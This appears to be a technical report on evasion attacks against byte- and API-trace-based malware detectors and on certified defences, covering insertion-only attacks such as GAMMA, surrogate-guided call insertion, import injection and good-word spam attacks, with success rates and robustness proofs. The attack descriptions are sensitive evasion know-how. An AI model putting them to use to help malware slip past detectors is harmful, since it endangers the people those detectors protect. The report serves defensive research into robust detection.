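# Insertion-only and general edit attacks on sequence-based malware detectors: what certified defences cover

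## Malware detectors that read sequences, and what a robustness certificate promises

A malware detector is software that labels programs as malicious or benign. Traditional antivirus products rely on signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware and usually miss anything new. A machine learning model trained on many labelled programs can recognise some malware that nobody has written a rule for. Many such models use an unordered summary of a program, such as the set of functions it imports. A sequence classifier instead takes an ordered list of elements and gives the whole list one label. In malware detection, the elements are usually the bytes of a file or the calls that a program makes to the operating system while it runs.

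Malware authors can alter a program until the detector changes its label. Some defences provide a certificate, which is a proof that no alteration of a stated kind can change the label. Some certificates hold for any amount of added material, but only if the attacker removes nothing, while others cover only a small number of additions, removals and replacements.

### Bytes and traces

Static analysis examines a file without running it, and its simplest input is the file's sequence of bytes. The standard model of this type is MalConv, a neural network for Windows executables that Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. As Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) describe it in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, MalConv takes up to 2 MB of a file, pads shorter files with a special symbol and truncates longer ones. The network turns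 each byte into a short learned vector. It then applies 128 filters to consecutive, non-overlapping windows of 500 bytes, keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and passes those 128 values to a final layer that classifies the file.

Raff and colleagues kept only the maximum so that a telltale pattern would count wherever it appeared, because the contents of an executable can be in almost any order as long as the pointers between them are correct. But the windows have fixed positions, so one extra byte near the start shifts every later byte by one place and changes the contents of every later window.

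MalConv, trained on 400,000 files, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files) of 88.1% on one test set and 89.6% on another. Byte-level detection has improved since. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) compared a transformer with a MalConv baseline on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. The transformer's accuracy was 98.35%, and MalConv's was 95.71%. Researchers still usually test attacks and certificates on MalConv.

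Dynamic analysis runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the program's API or system calls as an ordered list called a trace. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (Merilehto, 2026) uses a public collection of 340,105 samples, each stored as the ordered calls it made to 59 functions of one core Windows library.

Both inputs have limitations. Static analysis is fast and needs few resources, but malware authors often pack their programs, compressing or encrypting most of the file so that the real code appears only at run time. Dynamic analysis avoids much of this problem but takes more machines and time, and some malware hides its malicious behaviour when it detects a sandbox. A trace is also less stable than a file, because one malware sample produces different call sequences on different runs. *Tarallo*, an attack on behavioural detectors published in 2025, has to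 account for this variation.

Not every detector that receives a trace uses its order. Merilehto reproduced a detector that only counts how often each function occurs. On the first 2,500 calls, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87, with benign programs as the positive class. A version that counted triples of consecutive calls reached 0.71. Shuffling the calls within that stretch leaves the simple counts unchanged, so such reordering threatens only detectors that use order.

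### Evasion, and why the altered program has to work

An evasion attack changes a sample so that an already trained model mislabels it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts such attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including any defence built into it, so white-box attacks test the worst case. A black-box attacker, which is more realistic, has little or no knowledge of the model and typically learns by submitting samples and observing the label or score returned. Gray-box attackers fall in between. In malware detection, the attacker nearly always wants a malicious program to pass as benign.

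The program must also keep its malicious behaviour. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) builds a formal account around this requirement. The problem space contains real objects, in this case working programs, and the feature space contains the numbers or sequences that the detector computes from them. A feature mapping φ takes a program z to its features φ(z). An attacker who finds a feature-space point x′ that the detector classifies as benign still needs a program z′ with φ(z′) equal or close to x′, and φ generally has no inverse that would produce one.

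This difficulty takes different forms for the two kinds of sequence. A byte detector's φ does little more than cut or pad the file, so any sequence of bytes is a file, but most careless changes to an executable stop it from running. A trace detector's φ consists of running the program. An attacker can easily write down a harmless-looking trace, but still needs a program that produces it.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to specify four constraints for every attack: which transformations the attacker has available (perhaps only additions), which behaviour must survive, whether the result would look plausible to a human analyst, and whether it would withstand preprocessing such as the removal of dead code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so they define preserved behaviour relative to a chosen suite of tests. A threat model settles such matters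 in advance by specifying what the attacker can change, how much of it, and what the attacker knows.

### Four edits to a small trace

A hypothetical program opens a document, reads it, encrypts the contents, writes the result to a new file and removes the original. Its trace is (open, read, encrypt, write, remove). An attacker might add a call that gets the time, drop the last call, replace "write" with "append", or swap the last two calls.

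The edit distance between each result and the original is the smallest number of permitted single-element edits that turns one sequence into the other. Levenshtein distance, the most common version, permits insertion, deletion and substitution. Other versions permit fewer operations, and the table shows how this affects the distance. A dash means that the permitted operations cannot produce the new trace.

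| Change | New trace | Levenshtein distance | Insertions only | Insertions and deletions | Substitutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | open, read, time, encrypt, write, remove | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Deletion | open, read, encrypt, write | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Substitution | open, read, encrypt, append, remove | 1 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Reordering | open, read, encrypt, remove, write | 2 | – | 2 | 2 |

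The four changes differ in how much they disrupt the program. Asking for the time is harmless. Appending to an empty new file does the same job as writing to it, and the swap works if the encrypted text is already in memory. But dropping "remove" leaves the victim's document where it was, so the attacker would have to get rid of it another way.

An insertion-only adversary can only make changes like the first row. However much this attacker adds, the original trace survives as a subsequence, so removing the additions recovers it in its original order. A general edit attack may use any of the four kinds of change. Distances that permit insertions but no deletions, or the reverse, are asymmetric, as Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel*. For example, one insertion turns the five-call trace into the six-call one, but insertions alone can't turn it back.

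The edit distance used here has no operation for reordering, so moving a block of k elements can count as up to 2k edits, k deletions and k insertions. Moving a 1,000-byte function inside an executable may count as 2,000 edits, even though the program does exactly what it did before. In such a case, edit distance does not measure the attacker's effort. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, defend it as a reasonable proxy for effort when an attack makes many small local changes, because the distance then grows roughly in line with the number of steps. They acknowledge that other attacks make millions of byte edits.

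### What a certificate states

Write f for the detector, x for the input and N(x) for a set of sequences around x, its neighbourhood. A certificate at x is a proof that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

If the threat model allows at most r edits, the neighbourhood is a ball,

N(x) = {x′ : dist(x, x′) ≤ r},

and the largest r for which the proof goes through is the certified radius at x. If the threat model allows unlimited insertion, N(x) is the infinite set of all sequences that contain x as a subsequence. For malware, half of the equation is enough. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, require only that a malicious verdict stays malicious, since few attackers want a harmless program flagged.

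For the toy trace and r = 1, every neighbour can be checked directly. With 59 possible calls, the number in Merilehto's collection, there are 5 ways to delete a call, 290 ways to substitute one and 349 distinct results of inserting one, so 644 neighbours in all. This quickly becomes impractical for larger neighbourhoods. Huang and colleagues calculate that checking a byte sequence at radius 128 would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries to the detector. With unlimited insertion, the checking would never end. Certified defences therefore build the detector so that a general argument covers the whole neighbourhood. For example, in *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) build a monotone detector, meaning that its malware score cannot fall when something is added to the input. Random deletion takes a vote over many copies of the input, each with parts deleted at random.

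The equation's guarantee applies to a single input, and a second run of the same program may produce a different trace that needs its own certificate. Nor does a certificate show that the verdict was right. If the detector labels a piece of malware benign, a certificate at that input guarantees only that the label will stay benign within the certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test samples that the detector labels correctly and for which the certificate reaches a given radius. When the proof relies on random sampling, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the method may return no certificate for some inputs.

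### Certified and empirical robustness

Most evidence for robust malware detection comes instead from attacking a detector and counting how often the attack succeeds. The attack success rate is the share of initially detected malware samples that the detector classifies as benign after the attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that including malware the detector already misses would obscure the attack's effect. To compare defences fairly, the study attacks only malware that all of them detect.

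An attack success rate of zero means that the attacks tried failed under the limits the experimenters set. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 detected samples, with 60 seconds for each attack. On a set of 40 hand-picked features, an ordinary neural network and a monotone one both withstood every attack, scoring 100%, but only the monotone network's score is backed by a proof. The ordinary network might still fail against a different attack, or against one of the same eight if it ran for an hour.

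Past results give little reason to trust a defence that has only been tested empirically. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked sound against weak attackers until stronger ones broke them; a single paper used adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, to bypass 13 of them. A valid certificate guarantees that no attack inside its neighbourhood will succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Outside the neighbourhood it guarantees nothing, so robustness there can only be tested empirically.

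### Why guarantees for images do not carry over

Much of the theory of certificates was developed for image classifiers. An image has a fixed number of pixels, each with a numerical brightness. The usual neighbourhood of an image x contains every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is small and ‖·‖ is one of several measures of the total change in pixel values.

Adding a little numerical noise makes sense for image brightness but not for bytes. Huang and colleagues give the example of adding the noise (−0.09, 0.07, 0.01, 0.1) to the hexadecimal byte sequence (78, 74, 2D, 00). The result is not a sequence of bytes. Rounding it would not help, because closeness between byte values carries no meaning. A byte may stand for part of an instruction, a letter or a piece of an icon, and *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) concludes that there is no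 clear way to define a distance between two values. Adding noise to an entry in a trace, such as "Read", makes no sense either.

Length is another obstacle because a single insertion takes a sequence outside every fixed-length neighbourhood. Comparing sequences position by position is misleading even when their lengths match. For example, adding "time" to the front of the toy trace and dropping "remove" from the end changes all five positions with only two edits.

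Edit distance repairs these faults but still assumes that the change is small. This assumption has a rationale for images, where a person is not supposed to notice the change. Gimenez and colleagues object that nobody inspects the bytes of malware in this way. The victim's computer will run a large file as well as a small one, and the attacker only needs the program to work, however much of it is new. They argue that the threat model should limit the kinds of transformation but not the amount of change.

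The main byte-level certificate of Huang and colleagues covers edits of up to 128 bytes on most test files. That is more than the median change made by two published attacks on file headers, but the medians for other attacks run from tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. Limiting the kind of edit instead of the size also leaves a gap, because an insertion-only certificate no longer applies once the attacker replaces a single call.

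A certificate is useful only to the extent that its neighbourhood covers what attackers do. A neighbourhood may safely include files that no attacker would want, such as broken executables, because the proof is then stronger than it needs to be. Huang and colleagues accept this because working variants are too hard to specify. But a neighbourhood that omits something attackers can do leaves them a way in, which the word "certified" may hide. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves become a security risk. For the toy trace, the insertion-only neighbourhood includes a thousand added requests for the time, which fall far outside any small edit-distance ball, but it omits the replacement of "write" with "append", which falls inside the ball.

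## Attacks that only insert, and why defenders assume them

Researchers who assume an insertion-only adversary know that malware authors can also delete or replace calls and code, but argue that adding them is much easier. Any existing call or block of code may matter to what the malware does, and finding out requires studying the program. Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, write that removing calls safely takes manual analysis and so "cannot be scaled". Adding calls doesn't require this analysis, because nearly every API call has some harmless use, such as reading zero bytes from a file. Rosenberg and colleagues ruled out only two of the 314 call types that their sandbox records, those that end a process or shut down Windows.

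A Windows program file likewise has room for content that never runs. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues add only such content, so they don't need to run the malware after each change to check that it still works. An earlier attack that did run the malware took almost four minutes for 100 attempts. At the speeds Demetrio and colleagues measured, their attack would take 60 to 93 seconds.

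Many attackers also lack the source code. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, point to the trade in ready-made malware, whose buyers receive a finished program and perhaps a few settings to fill in. A tool that adds calls to a finished program makes evasion possible for buyers as well as developers.

These arguments are about effort, and they apply less well to a developer who has the source code and understands it. The argument from scale also has a weakness. In the 2018 paper, Rosenberg and colleagues reject spreading the effort of an attack over many samples because, they argue, an attacker usually wants to disguise a single piece of malware. But an attacker with only one program to disguise has time to analyse it by hand.

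Herzog and colleagues consider only additions and leave removal and obfuscation out of scope, though they call both feasible. Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach Based on Critical Behavior Unit Learning*, repeat that deleting or modifying behaviour may break the malware, yet their threat model also lets the attacker replace a behaviour with an equivalent one. The insertion-only assumption fairly describes a low-effort, automated attack on a finished program, but malware authors can also make other changes.

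### Good words in spam

Email spam is an early example of evasion by addition. Spammers noticed that filters had learned which words appear mostly in legitimate email, and began adding those words to their messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well this worked against two kinds of filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages.

One was a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the evidence up. Its score for a message with features X₁, …, Xₙ is

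log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)],

and it blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A word that is more common in legitimate email contributes a negative term. The spammer can leave every incriminating word in place and add enough negative terms to bring the total below the threshold. The other filter, a maximum entropy model, also adds up weights but learns them differently.

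Lowd and Meek set a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter to block 10% of legitimate email, then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained random words. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, without sending any test messages.

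Spammers who could send test messages needed to add fewer words. After about 3,000 queries, they needed 59 words against naive Bayes, and after about 4,000, they needed 20 against maximum entropy. With more than 60,000 queries, they needed only 29 against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking, but it was easier to evade once the attacker could query it, because it gave some words very large negative weights.

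The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. Word lists obtained by querying the filter had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%, and retraining on attacked messages restored it to roughly its original level. Retraining works only if the filter learns the new words faster than spammers can find others, and it doesn't guarantee that the filter will withstand the next list.

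Similar attacks soon appeared elsewhere in security. Herzog and colleagues describe two that followed the attacks on spam filters. Attackers evaded a phishing-page classifier in Chrome by inserting features of legitimate pages, and inserting content into malicious PDFs lowered a detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. On Android, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded detectors by transplanting code from benign apps into malware.

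### Why added material outweighs the evidence

Suppose a detector scores each call in the toy trace (open, read, encrypt, write, remove), giving 3 to "encrypt", 2 to "remove" and 0 to the rest. It adds up the scores and flags any trace that totals at least 3, so it flags this one, which totals 5. Suppose it also gives −0.5 to each request for the time, because benign programs make that call often. Inserting five such requests lowers the total to 2.5, and the program passes with "encrypt" and "remove" still in the trace.

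Averaging is even weaker. The original trace has an average score of 1. If the detector flags averages of at least 0.6, an attacker can evade it by adding four calls that score zero, which lowers the average to 5/9, or about 0.56. Any call that looks less malicious than the average lowers it, so the added calls don't have to look benign. The largest score would stay at 3 however many such calls the attacker added.

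Neural networks can have the same weakness. Herzog and colleagues show that when a network's input is a list of which features are present, its first layer computes a set of sums, one for each internal signal. Added features can cancel a signal that points to malware or build up one that points to benign software. Taking maxima prevents the cancellation, but an attacker can still evade detection by raising a benign signal if the later layers count it against a malicious one.

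MalConv fits this description. It keeps the strongest response of each filter, so appending benign bytes to a file does not change the responses to earlier malicious windows. But the final layer can count some filters as evidence of benign software, and an attacker can add bytes that trigger those filters.

### Benign content added to files

GAMMA, an attack by Demetrio and colleagues, takes content from 75 sections of benign programs and adds some of it to a malicious file. (A section is one of the large blocks in a Windows executable.) One version, called padding, adds the content after the end of the file, and the other adds it as one or more new sections. The attack repeatedly queries the detector to find a mixture that lowers the malware score without making the file too large.

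The experiments used 500 malware samples to attack two detectors. One was a version of MalConv, and the other was a set of decision trees that uses 2,381 features such as byte frequencies, text strings and imported functions. The table gives the share of malware detected, with the average amount of added content in brackets, when the attack put almost no penalty on size.

| Detector | No attack | Padding | New sections |
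|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 69% | 6% (927 KB) | 4% (935 KB) |
| Decision trees | 95% | 28% (941 KB) | 14% (1,227 KB) |

With a heavy penalty on size, padding averaged about 300 KB and left detection at 63% for MalConv and 52% for the trees. Random bytes had only a slight effect, so the choice of content mattered. New sections hurt the trees more than padding did, because they change features that describe the file's structure as well as its content. Added content also dilutes those of the trees' features that are shares of the whole file, such as the frequency of each byte value.

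GAMMA also worked against some commercial products that it had never queried. On VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus engines, an average of 46.6 engines flagged the original samples and 34.5 flagged the versions with new sections. Adding 50 KB of random content alone reduced the average to 40.8, so nearly half of the drop required no benign material. GAMMA has no effect on detectors that read traces, because the added content never runs.

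Some detectors are vulnerable to much smaller additions. Every Windows program carries a list of the system functions it imports, and an attacker can add functions to the list that the program never uses. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the import lists of 3,799 executables. Before the attack, it recognised 87.5% of the malware. A generative model then chose imports to make each malware sample resemble one of five kinds of benign software, such as office or security tools. The detector recognised 30% of the malware after 20 imports were added, and 5% after 50.

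The attack's success depended almost entirely on which imports were added. Adding 20 random imports left recall at 0.87, and adding the 20 most common imports in the chosen kind of software reduced it only to 0.69. The attacker in this study knew which features the detector used and had similar training data, but did not know the detector's weights. Results also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in recall at 20 imports.

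Dautartas and colleagues also modified ten real malware files and submitted them to VirusTotal. With 50 added imports, the average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3. They compared only the original and attacked files, so some of the drop may come from the rebuilt import table rather than the chosen imports. GAMMA's results with random payloads suggest that such side effects can be large.

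### Harmless calls added to traces

An import list has no order, so adding imports can only change the balance of evidence for and against malware. Adding a call to a trace also separates calls that were next to each other.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in 2017 on detectors trained on traces from a collection of 500,000 programs, half of them malicious. Each detector split a trace into windows of 140 calls, classified every window, and flagged the whole program if any window looked malicious. An attacker therefore has to change every window that triggers the detector, and gains nothing by adding windows of benign calls.

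The attacker could see only the detector's labels. They generated 2,240 training examples from 70 initial samples, labelled them by querying the detector, and trained a surrogate model to imitate it. They then inserted calls at random positions in each window, using the surrogate to choose each call, until the detector accepted the window.

This attack succeeded on 99.99% of detected malware against an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence in order, and on at least 93% against every other neural network tested. It was less effective against simpler models, whose decision boundaries were less like the surrogate's, succeeding about 70% of the time against logistic regression and 71% against a support vector machine. Inserting calls without the surrogate's guidance was much less effective, succeeding 50% of the time against one of the networks.

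The reported number of additions against the LSTM was tiny, at about two calls per sample. The figure in the paper is 0.0017% of an average trace of about 100,000 calls, but the restated figure in the 2018 paper is 0.017% of about 10,000. This discrepancy is a reason for caution, although both versions come to about the same number of added calls.

Rosenberg and colleagues also built a tool that makes a finished program issue the extra calls as it runs. They checked 18,000 modified samples, and all of them still made their original calls in the original order. One was the WannaCry ransomware. The LSTM had detected the original version, although its training data contained no WannaCry samples, but it classified the modified version as benign. The modified version still encrypted the victim's files.

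Training a surrogate takes many queries, about 2,258 in this case, and a cloud detection service may charge for each one or block a customer who looks suspicious. The 2018 attack by Rosenberg and colleagues used no surrogate. It started with many additions generated by a model trained to produce benign-looking traces, then removed as many as it could while the malware still evaded detection. Against the LSTM, it needed an average of 143 queries and succeeded 88% of the time. A variant with access to the detector's confidence score succeeded about 98% of the time.

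As in the spam experiments, attacks that made fewer queries added more material. The label-only attack lengthened the average trace by 22% against the LSTM, or about 31 calls for every 140. These additions push some of the original calls into the next window, but the calls that remain should have been enough to recognise the malware. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a detector with windows of only 100 calls was almost as accurate as one with 140, so the displaced calls probably don't explain the attack's success on their own.

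Rosenberg and colleagues capped additions at 70 calls per window, and higher caps gave higher success rates. They give two reasons why a real attacker would limit additions. Extra calls slow the malware down, and ransomware needs to encrypt the important files before someone switches off the computer. Very large numbers of additions may also alert other defences, such as those that monitor processor use. Neither reason gives a defender a specific limit to rely on.

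### How many calls newer detectors require

The attack in *Tarallo* chooses both which calls to add and where to add them, because few calls are malicious or benign in themselves and the effect of an added call depends on the sequence it interrupts. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector they attacked, which was published in 2022. It combines several kinds of neural network and represents each call by its category, its action and the object it acts on. The table shows success rates on 2,708 recorded malware traces, with a limit on how much each attack could add.

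| How the attack inserts calls | Up to 20% added | Up to 50% added | Up to 70% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses both call and position | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Chooses the call only (2017 method) | 64.9% | 85.6% | 92.6% |
| Chooses neither | 26.7% | 36.7% | 70.2% |

The new method needed an average of 27 added calls and a median of 12. The 2017 method needed an average of 202 and a median of 110, compared with about two in the original experiments. The newer detector forced the old attack to add far more calls, but the new method removed most of that increase. In the last row, random imports did almost nothing to the import-based detector, while enough random calls got 70% of these traces past the call-based detector, as one would expect if that detector depends on calls appearing close together.

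These figures come from edited recordings. *Tarallo* also modified the malware itself and ran it again. This is harder because the attack can use only functions that the program already imports, and because behaviour varies between runs. Between 57% and 99% of the new runs evaded the detector. The 99% rate comes from only 73 runs, using programs with very few usable functions and additions limited to 5%. In the broadest test, the two versions of the attack succeeded in 57% of 1,414 runs and 65% of 1,571.

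The attacks succeeded between 47% and 63% of the time against a second detector that the attackers could not inspect. This detector had failed to recognise the original malware at its recommended setting, so the researchers made it more sensitive, until it wrongly flagged between 10% and 33% of benign programs. Nobody would deploy it that way, so the result is weak evidence about products in use. The modified malware kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases, which the researchers regard as a lower bound because some of the differences may be ordinary variation.

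Insertions can weaken a detector even when the attacker never queries it. Zhan and colleagues inserted generated benign calls at random positions in Android traces. At an injection rate of 40%, the F1 score of an LSTM-based detector fell from 98.7% to 75.3%.

### Appending and inserting anywhere

Insertion-only attacks differ in where they add new elements. An attacker who only appends leaves every original element in its old position. If the attacker can insert anywhere, the original elements are only guaranteed to stay in the same order.

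A detector that reads only the first 2 MB of a file ignores bytes appended beyond that point, but inserting bytes near the start can push malicious code past the limit. Appending calls to a trace also does little against the detectors that Rosenberg and colleagues attacked, because they flag the whole trace if any window is malicious, and appending leaves every complete window unchanged. Their attacks and the one in *Tarallo* all insert calls among the existing ones.

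Whether an attack only inserts depends on what the detector reads. GAMMA's padding only adds bytes, but its new sections also require replacing some bytes in the file's header, which records how many sections there are and where they begin. Adding imports also replaces bytes. The import list only grows, but the real files that Dautartas and colleagues modified also needed changes to existing entries. Filling the unused gaps between sections, another technique that Demetrio and colleagues list, adds no bytes and overwrites existing zeros. A certificate for unlimited insertion could therefore cover the import attack if it applies to the import list, but would not if it applies to the byte sequence.

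The defender also has far fewer possible originals to consider when the attacker can only append than when the attacker can insert anywhere. If the attacker can only append, the original must be one of the n prefixes of the n-element sequence the detector receives. A detector could classify every prefix and flag the program if any of them looked malicious. Appended material could then never hide malware that the detector would have caught in its original form, though there would be more false alarms. If the attacker can insert anywhere, the original may be any of up to 2ⁿ subsequences, which is more than 10⁴² for a single window of 140 calls.

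## What a guarantee against unlimited insertion requires

A detector cannot check up to 2ⁿ possible originals one at a time, so a guarantee against unlimited insertion has to follow from how the detector classifies a sequence. Gimenez and colleagues worked out the conditions for programs in general, and these conditions become much more specific for sequences.

### Ordering programs by what an attacker can reach

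Let M be the set of transformations that the threat model allows, and write P ≤ₘ P′ if an attacker can turn program P into program P′ using any number of transformations from M. This relation is a preorder because P ≤ₘ P for every program P, and if P ≤ₘ P′ and P′ ≤ₘ P″, then P ≤ₘ P″. Unlike the usual order on numbers, it may hold in neither direction between two programs, or in both directions between two different programs.

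A detector computes features φ(P), gives them a score f(φ(P)), and flags the program if the score is at least a threshold τ. Gimenez and colleagues call it robust if, whenever P ≤ₘ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

This protects only malicious verdicts. *Robust Learning against Logical Adversaries* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition, under which benign verdicts must also survive attack. No useful detector can meet that standard on every input if the attacker can insert freely. Insertions can turn the empty sequence into any other, so every sequence would need the same label as the empty one.

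Gimenez and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for the one-sided guarantee. Suppose no allowed transformation can lower any feature, so that P ≤ₘ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every coordinate. Suppose also that raising features never lowers the score. Then for any flagged program P and any P′ it can reach,

τ ≤ f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)),

and the detector flags P′ as well. The proof needs both conditions. A monotone classifier that reads each byte value's share of the file has no guarantee, because added content dilutes those shares.

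The paper also gives a proof of the converse, that every robust detector is a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. The proof ranks all feature vectors by the detector's score and replaces each vector with its rank, so that a higher rank always means a higher score. It assumes that an allowed transformation never lowers the rank, but this doesn't follow from the paper's definition of robustness, because with a threshold of 0.5, a score can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the verdict.

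The converse does hold for the 0/1 verdict. A robust verdict never changes from 1 to 0 when content is added, so it is a monotone feature. Herzog and colleagues cite the result as showing that monotonicity is necessary for robustness to additions, which is true of the verdict but not of the score.

In this corrected form the converse is almost trivial, because the processing step already does all the detecting. The converse rules out any fundamentally different kind of robust detector but doesn't help in finding a good one. For sequences, however, the monotone features can be described exactly.

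### Finite lists of forbidden subsequences

An insertion-only adversary who starts from a sequence x can reach exactly the supersequences of x, which are the sequences that contain x as a subsequence. A detector is therefore robust to unlimited insertion if and only if the set of sequences it flags as malicious is upward-closed, meaning that the set contains every supersequence of each of its members. *The Ideal Approach to Computing Closed Subsets in Well-Quasi-Ordering* (2019) gives two examples of upward-closed sets over the letters a, b and c: the sequences with at least one a and at least two b's, and the sequences of length two or more.

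If we keep removing elements from a malicious sequence for as long as some removal leaves it malicious, we end with a minimal malicious sequence, one with no shorter malicious subsequence. So a sequence is malicious exactly when it contains a minimal one. In the first example, the minimal sequences are abb, bab and bba. For a detector that reads 59 kinds of call and flags every trace of two or more calls, they are the 59² = 3,481 possible pairs.

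If the alphabet is finite, the list of minimal sequences is also finite. By Higman's lemma (1952), any infinite list of sequences over a finite alphabet includes one that is a subsequence of a later one. No minimal sequence can contain another as a subsequence, so an infinite list of them would contradict the lemma.

The proof in *Dickson's Lemma, Higman's Theorem and Beyond* (2018) uses a "minimal bad sequence". An infinite series of traces is bad if no trace in it is a subsequence of a later one. If bad series exist, we can build one by choosing at each step the shortest trace that can continue a bad series. None of the chosen traces is empty, since the empty trace is a subsequence of every trace. There are finitely many kinds of call, so infinitely many of the chosen traces begin with the same call, say "open".

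Suppose we remove that first "open" from each of those traces, then put in front of them all the traces that came before the first of them in the original series. The new series has a shorter trace at the first place where it differs from the original, so it cannot be bad, and one of its traces must be a subsequence of a later one. If both of these traces lost an "open", restoring it to both keeps the earlier one a subsequence of the later one. If only the later trace lost an "open", the earlier one is still a subsequence of the longer original. If neither did, both were already in the original series. In every case, the original series was not bad.

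Any detector over a finite alphabet that is robust to unlimited insertion, including a large neural network, gives the same verdicts as a finite list of forbidden subsequences. It flags a trace if the trace contains at least one of them. Each feature guaranteed by the converse records whether the trace contains a particular subsequence on the list. Any listed subsequence found in a flagged trace certifies the verdict, because insertions cannot remove it.

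It is also easy to check a trace against such a list. *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* (2014) gives the regular expression Σ\*a₁Σ\*a₂…aₙΣ\* for the sequences that contain a₁, a₂, …, aₙ in that order, where Σ\* stands for any sequence. A simple program can read the trace once from left to right and track how far it has matched each pattern.

### Making an ordinary detector robust

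There are two standard ways to make a set upward-closed. The upward closure adds every sequence that contains a malicious one. The upward interior keeps only the malicious sequences whose supersequences are all malicious.

The scoring detector from the toy example shows how different the interior and closure can be. It gives 3 to "encrypt", 2 to "remove" and −0.5 to each request for the time, and flags totals of at least 3. Its interior is empty, because adding enough requests for the time brings any trace's total below 3. Its closure flags every trace that would reach 3 without those requests, so the list of forbidden subsequences has two entries, (encrypt) and (remove, remove). The closure flags everything the original detector flagged, but also harmless programs whose requests for the time had kept their totals below 3, such as a backup tool that encrypts one file and checks the clock.

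Higman's lemma does not bound the length of the list. If the detector is a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace while moving between a fixed number of states, *The height of piecewise-testable languages and the complexity of the logic* (2015) bounds the length of each pattern. An automaton never repeats a state while accepting a minimal sequence, because removing the elements read between the two visits would leave a shorter sequence that it also accepts. Every pattern therefore has fewer elements than the automaton has states, though there may be a great many patterns.

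Recovering the list by querying a detector is harder. *Active Learning of Upward-Closed Sets of Words* (2025) describes a procedure that goes through all sequences in turn and collects the malicious ones. It relies on a strong kind of query that tests whether a family of sequences contains any malicious member. Someone who can submit only single traces can never be sure that the list isn't missing a longer forbidden pattern.

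The more serious difficulty is false alarms. If the detector passes a benign trace, it must also pass every subsequence of that trace. Suppose a benign program's trace splits into three stretches, each containing all 59 functions in Merilehto's collection. Any function can then supply the first call from the first stretch, the second call from the second and the third call from the third, so the trace contains all 205,379 possible three-call subsequences. The detector would therefore flag the trace if it had any forbidden pattern of three calls or fewer. Avoiding this requires longer patterns, or elements more specific than function names.

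### Adjacent calls and calls with gaps

Herzog and colleagues prove their guarantee for detectors whose input is a set of features. Since their attacker only adds features, non-negative weights are enough to make the score monotone. The same argument does not apply when the features are runs of consecutive calls in a trace, because inserting a call can remove such features as well as add them.

Suppose a detector gives a weight of 1 to the run "read, encrypt, write", gives 0 to everything else, and flags any trace that scores at least 1. It flags the toy trace (open, read, encrypt, write, remove). If the attacker inserts a time request between "read" and "encrypt", the run is broken and the score drops to 0. The detector then misses the trace, even though it has no negative weights and the attacker only made an insertion.

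One insertion can break up to k − 1 of the runs of k consecutive calls in a sequence. Single calls (k = 1) are therefore safe, but longer runs are safe only if the attacker is limited to appending calls.

A subsequence pattern still matches after any insertion because the subsequence relation ≼ is transitive. If a pattern p ≼ x, and inserting calls into x produces y, then x ≼ y and therefore p ≼ y. Non-negative weights on such patterns therefore give a monotone score. However, the patterns must allow gaps of any length. A rule such as "encrypt, then remove within ten calls" fails once the attacker inserts ten more calls between the two.

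The table shows whether each of three patterns still matches each of the four edited versions of the toy trace from the start of the report.

| Change | "read, encrypt, write" with no gaps | (read, encrypt, write) with gaps | (encrypt, remove) with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "time" after "read" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete "remove" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replace "write" with "append" | No | No | Yes |
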